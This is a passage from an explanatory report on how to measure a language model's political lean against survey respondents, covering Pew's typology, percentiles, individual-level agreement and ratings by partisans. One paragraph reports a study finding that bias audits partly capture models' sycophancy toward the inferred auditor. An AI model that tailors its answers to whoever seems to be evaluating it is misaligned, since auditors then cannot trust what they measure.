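The main cost is precision. For a share near 50 percent, the margin of error before weighting is

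$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

where n is the number of people in the group. The 2022 Pew poll that Kang and colleagues used had 1,886 self-described Democrats, which gives a margin of about 2.3 percentage points. If a researcher split them into nine equal groups of about 210, each group's margin would be about 6.8 points. Weighting makes this worse. The margins that Pew published for the nine groups in its latest political typology, described below, are about a third larger than the formula gives. An increase like that would turn 6.8 points into about 9.

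Small groups can also look further from a model than they are. Suppose half of a group would say yes to a question, and a model says yes half the time. Sampling error alone would put them about 0.9 percentage points apart on average in a sample of 1,886 people and about 2.8 points apart in a sample of 210. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the difference between the two samples, because distances can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel. On OpinionQA's scale, that difference is about 0.02, as large as some of the gaps that researchers might read as a political lean. The problem mostly disappears when the model's answers are far from the group's.

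Comparisons with smaller groups still use average answers, which may not match the views of anyone in the group. For example, Broockman's five imaginary constituents, each liberal on three issues and conservative on two, could all be Strong Democrats.

### One topic at a time

Scoring a model separately on topics such as guns, abortion and health care keeps its liberal answers on one topic from hiding its conservative answers on another. This method comes from research on language models, and several of the studies discussed earlier use it.

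Santurkar and colleagues went further and named the best-matching group on each of 23 topics. They calculated a model's similarity to every group on the questions about one topic and picked the group with the highest score. They also found the group with the highest average over all topics, counting each topic equally. Their summary score is the share of topics on which the two match:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(G_t=G^*)$$

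Here T is the number of topics, G_t is the closest group on topic t and G* is the closest group overall. The researchers averaged the score over traits such as ideology, income and religion, and called it consistency. It measures whether a model resembles the same group across topics, not whether its answers all fall on one political side. Scores ranged from 0.388 for text-ada-001, a small tuned model, to 0.622 for ada, a small base model. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575.

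The score is hard to interpret because the rule ignores how much closer a model is to one group than to the others. If a model were closest to liberals on 12 topics and to the very liberal on the other 11, its score for ideology would be only 0.52, even though it was closest to a left-leaning group on every topic. Ada's high score may not reflect its politics at all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, and that could easily be the same group on many topics.

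A simpler method is to count the questions on which a model is closer to each party. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divided the parties most. These results imply a share between 51 and 60 percent on the remaining 1,247 questions, which is close to an even split. A researcher who wants to know which side a model takes should therefore report the divisive questions separately.

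The same study argues that such audits partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. If so, sorting the questions by topic won't remove this effect.

### Groups based on opinions instead of party

Pew's political typology, which comes from research on voters, groups people by their views rather than by party. Pew has published nine editions since 1987. For the latest, Kiley and colleagues surveyed 10,357 adults in November 2025 and sorted them into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about government, the economy, immigration, religion and other subjects.

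The researchers first put all the questions on a common scale, so that each had the same influence. On 12 of the five-point questions, they also widened the distance between the middle option and the options on either side, which more clearly separates people who take opposite sides. They then grouped people by clustering around medoids. A medoid is the member of a group whose answers are closest, in total, to those of the other members. The researchers looked for nine medoids such that everyone else was as close as possible to one of them.

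These are the resulting groups, with people who lean towards a party counted as members:

| Group | Share of adults | Share of Democrats | Share of Republicans | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 7% | 14% | under 1% | 4.5 |
| Loyal Liberals | 11% | 21% | under 1% | 3.2 |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | 18% | 4% | 4.2 |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | 24% | 10% | 3.3 |
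| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | 9% | 8% | 5.4 |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | 9% | 14% | 3.6 |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | 5% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | 1% | 25% | 3.7 |
| No Apologies Right | 9% | under 1% | 19% | 3.8 |

Only about a third of Democrats belong to the two most liberal groups, Leftward Progressives and Loyal Liberals, and even those two disagree. 81 percent of Leftward Progressives think that Americans have little or no control over how financially successful they will be, compared with 33 percent of Loyal Liberals. The figure is 65 percent in the Left-Out Left and 29 percent in the Order and Opportunity Left.

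Weighting the groups by their share of Democrats suggests that about 44 percent of all Democrats hold this view, though the estimate is approximate because each group's figure includes its Republican members. The four left-leaning groups contain 77 percent of Democrats, and in none of them is the share who hold it within 10 points of 44 percent. A model that matched the Democratic average on this question would therefore not represent any of these groups accurately.

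The typology can also show disagreements that don't follow party lines. *Pew Research Center's How the political typology groups feel about the Republican and Democratic parties (2026)* reports that 39 percent of the Left-Out Left feel that neither party represents them well, although the group votes heavily for Democrats. But a model's resemblance to one of these groups doesn't always show which party it is closer to, because some groups include people from both. The Order and Opportunity Left is 65 percent Democratic and 25 percent Republican, and the Pragmatic and Polite Right is 56 percent Republican and 37 percent Democratic.

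Average answers for the nine groups also hide disagreement within each group. When Pew asked how important it is for the country to maintain secure borders, 20 percent of Leftward Progressives chose "extremely" or "very" important, 45 percent chose "somewhat", and most of the rest rated it lower. Among the Unconventional Right, 43 percent say abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, and a little over half disagree. A researcher could avoid averaging by comparing a model with the nine medoids, who are real people with their own combinations of answers, but nine people provide little basis for conclusions about a country.

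Kiley and colleagues also warn that the many choices made in forming the groups can have a "dramatic impact" on the result, though they found similar features in the different versions they tried. They formed the groups using registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to them. They chose the number of groups partly by judging which set of groups was most meaningful. Pew also redraws the groups in each edition, so researchers can't use them to track models over many years.

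Applying the typology to a model raises further problems. Some of the 30 questions are about the respondent's own life, such as how closely they follow public affairs, and a model has no true answer to give. Pew's online quiz uses 24 of the questions and places everyone in a group, so even random answers would get a label. Researchers have still given models the quiz, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) lists it among the tests that studies of political bias typically use.

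Statisticians have ways to avoid forcing each person into one group. Wongkamthong (2024), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Mixture of Products of Multinomial Distributions*, applied one of them to the 2016 American National Election Study. It assumes that the population contains several political profiles and that each person is a blend of them. The chance that person i gives answer d to question j is

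$$P(x_{ij}=d)=\sum_k \pi_{ik}\,\phi_{kd}^{(j)}$$

where π is the weight of profile k in that person's blend, and φ is the chance that someone answering purely from profile k would choose d. For example, suppose someone is 70 percent liberal profile and 30 percent conservative profile, and the profiles support a tax rise 90 and 20 percent of the time. That person supports it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. The method also estimates the number of profiles from the data, which older methods need the researcher to choose.

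A language model could also be described as a blend of profiles, which would probably fit it better than a single label. But the formula treats each answer as a separate draw from the blend, so with only a liberal and a conservative profile, someone who is conservative on economics and liberal on everything else could get the same blend as someone whose answers are mixed at random. The method can tell them apart only if it finds an additional profile, such as a libertarian one. Wongkamthong's paper demonstrates the technique on voters and isn't meant to determine how many kinds of Democrat there are.

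### Placing a model among individuals

A percentile answers the question that the averages leave open, which is how many Democrats are further left than a model. The researcher gives the model and every respondent an ideology score, s, and adds up the survey weights, w, of the Democrats with lower (more liberal) scores than the model's:

$$\text{share further left}=\sum_{i\in \text{Dem}} w_i\,\mathbf{1}(s_i<s_m)$$

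Suppose a model gives 38 liberal answers out of 46, and 30 percent of Democrats give more than 38, 8 percent give exactly 38, and 62 percent give fewer. The model would be left of most Democrats, but not extreme for a Democrat. It's best to report ties separately, since many people may have the same score as a very consistent model.

This method does not require splitting the sample. The percentile is a share of the whole party, so with 1,886 Democrats its margin of error is at most about 2.3 points before weighting. Aldahoul and colleagues had a score for every voter and could have calculated the percentile.

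A percentile has the same weakness as the score behind it, because two people with the same score can disagree on most questions. To find out whether anyone shares a model's actual opinions, a researcher has to compare its answers with each person's:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(m_j=x_{ij})$$

This is the share of the n questions on which the model's answer, m, matches respondent i's. Voting-advice websites do something similar for people. Smartvote, a Swiss site whose questions Barmettler gave to models, made 2.1 million recommendations in 2023 by matching voters with candidates.

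Reporting the party of the respondent who most closely matches the model can mislead, because a close match can easily be luck. If each Democrat had a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the model on each of 46 questions, independently of the others, the best match among 1,886 Democrats would typically agree on about 83 percent of the questions. The best match among 200 would typically agree on about 78 percent, so the party with more people in the sample would tend to supply the closest match.

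It is safer to set a threshold beforehand, such as the 70 percent agreement that Hwang and colleagues used for pairs of people, and count how many members of each party reach it. This count would distinguish the invented groups A and B introduced at the beginning, even though their averages are identical.

The party a model appears closest to can depend on the measure used. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler placed Swiss politicians and models on a two-dimensional map based on their questionnaire answers. The models were on average nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre on the map, but their answers generally agreed most with those of the Social Democrats and the Greens. The map captures only about two thirds of the variation among politicians, so a researcher looking for a model's nearest neighbours should use the full set of answers.

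Barmettler also found that the leading models from different families agreed with one another 92.3 percent on average, more than politicians from the same party did. The people most like one of these models probably include many of the people most like the others.

This kind of comparison requires each respondent's answers, so it can't use surveys that publish only percentages. It also gets harder as the number of questions grows, because almost no two people give the same answer to every question.

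### Questions about concrete policies

None of these groupings can show how radical an opinion is if the survey only asks whether people agree or disagree. Broockman's questions for voters could show this because they offer seven policies on each issue, ordered from left to right. A researcher would have a model choose one policy on each issue, then report the share of Democrats who chose a policy at least as far left. Two models that both "support gun control" would get different results if one chose background checks and the other chose a handgun ban.

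Someone has to write the options and put them in order, and people can reasonably disagree about the order. The researcher also needs a survey that asked partisans the same questions, and most existing surveys didn't.

Barmettler's referendum test, which used the official government booklets on real Swiss proposals, is the nearest equivalent for models. On the questionnaire, the models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more. But the test allowed only two answers, so it gives little information about extremity.

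Unlike invented policies, real ones may appear in a model's training data. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 Swiss referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. The model may just be very good at finding the Swiss centre, but it may also have memorized the results. Answers can also vary with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral's model did so only half the time.

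### Asking partisans to judge the answers

All the comparisons so far require a model to choose an answer. *The Neutral Mask* argues that this forced choice rules out a balanced response and may have produced the left lean found in earlier studies. The tuned model in that study responded neutrally to all 84 prompts, presenting several perspectives each time.

In the 2025 Stanford ratings mentioned earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided the problem by letting models write freely and asking Americans to judge the results. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. People saw the answers in pairs without knowing which models wrote them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Each of the 10,007 people made 18 judgments, for a total of 180,126. The researchers averaged the judgments to score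 each model.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the lean was stronger than Democrats did. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people judged unslanted. The format can't explain the whole lean, because many of these models also seemed left-leaning when they could have given a balanced answer.

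This method comes from research on models, and it measures something different from a survey comparison. xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey test, but Grok was the most left-slanted of the major models in the late-summer ratings. The tests used different model versions and questions, which may account for some of the difference, but a model can also give conservative survey answers and still write in a way that readers find liberal.

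The ratings also have problems. People who dislike the facts may see an accurate answer as biased, and Hall told Harrison that surveys this large cost too much to run regularly. Using models as judges would be cheaper, but Hall reports that their judgments often differ from those of real Americans. The statement that Democrats see a left slant also describes a party average, which may hide many Democrats who don't see one.

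*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that last problem by grouping raters according to their position on each issue. A Republican who wants abortion to be legal counts on the "legal" side, along with most Democrats. More than a third of Republicans hold that view, so grouping raters this way could change the result considerably.

The study covered 20 issues and took its prompts from real posts on Reddit. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one response on each. Besides the usual responses of five models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write a response for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph from each. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

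| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Four of the five models pleased the liberal side more. Grok pleased both sides about equally, but its responses got clearly less approval than the balanced ones. The researchers therefore define neutrality by looking for responses that can't gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, then choosing the one with the smallest approval gap between the sides. They don't define it as a lack of slant because a refusal could meet that definition and please nobody. The balanced response met the researchers' standard on 60 percent of issues.

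The results for single issues are less certain. Each type of response received about 186 ratings per issue, or roughly 93 from each side if the sides were equal in number, so some types may have won an issue by chance. Balance also lowered approval on certain topics, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the response included both sides instead of only theirs.

### Which comparison fits which claim

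Ratings show how a model's answers look to readers, so they can't establish whose opinions the answers match. For the three claims set out at the beginning, these are the comparisons that can provide the evidence:

| Claim about a model | Comparison that can support it | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| It is closer to Democrats than to Republicans | The gap between its distances from the two parties on questions that divide them, checked against individual members if the model is near the middle | Research on models |
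| It is more liberal than Democrats | The share of individual Democrats with a more liberal score; to call its positions extreme, its choices among concrete policies as well | Percentiles: research on models. Policy options: research on voters |
| It has opinions like a Democrat's | The share of individual Democrats who agree with it on most questions, next to the same share for Republicans | Carried over from voting-advice websites and research on voters |
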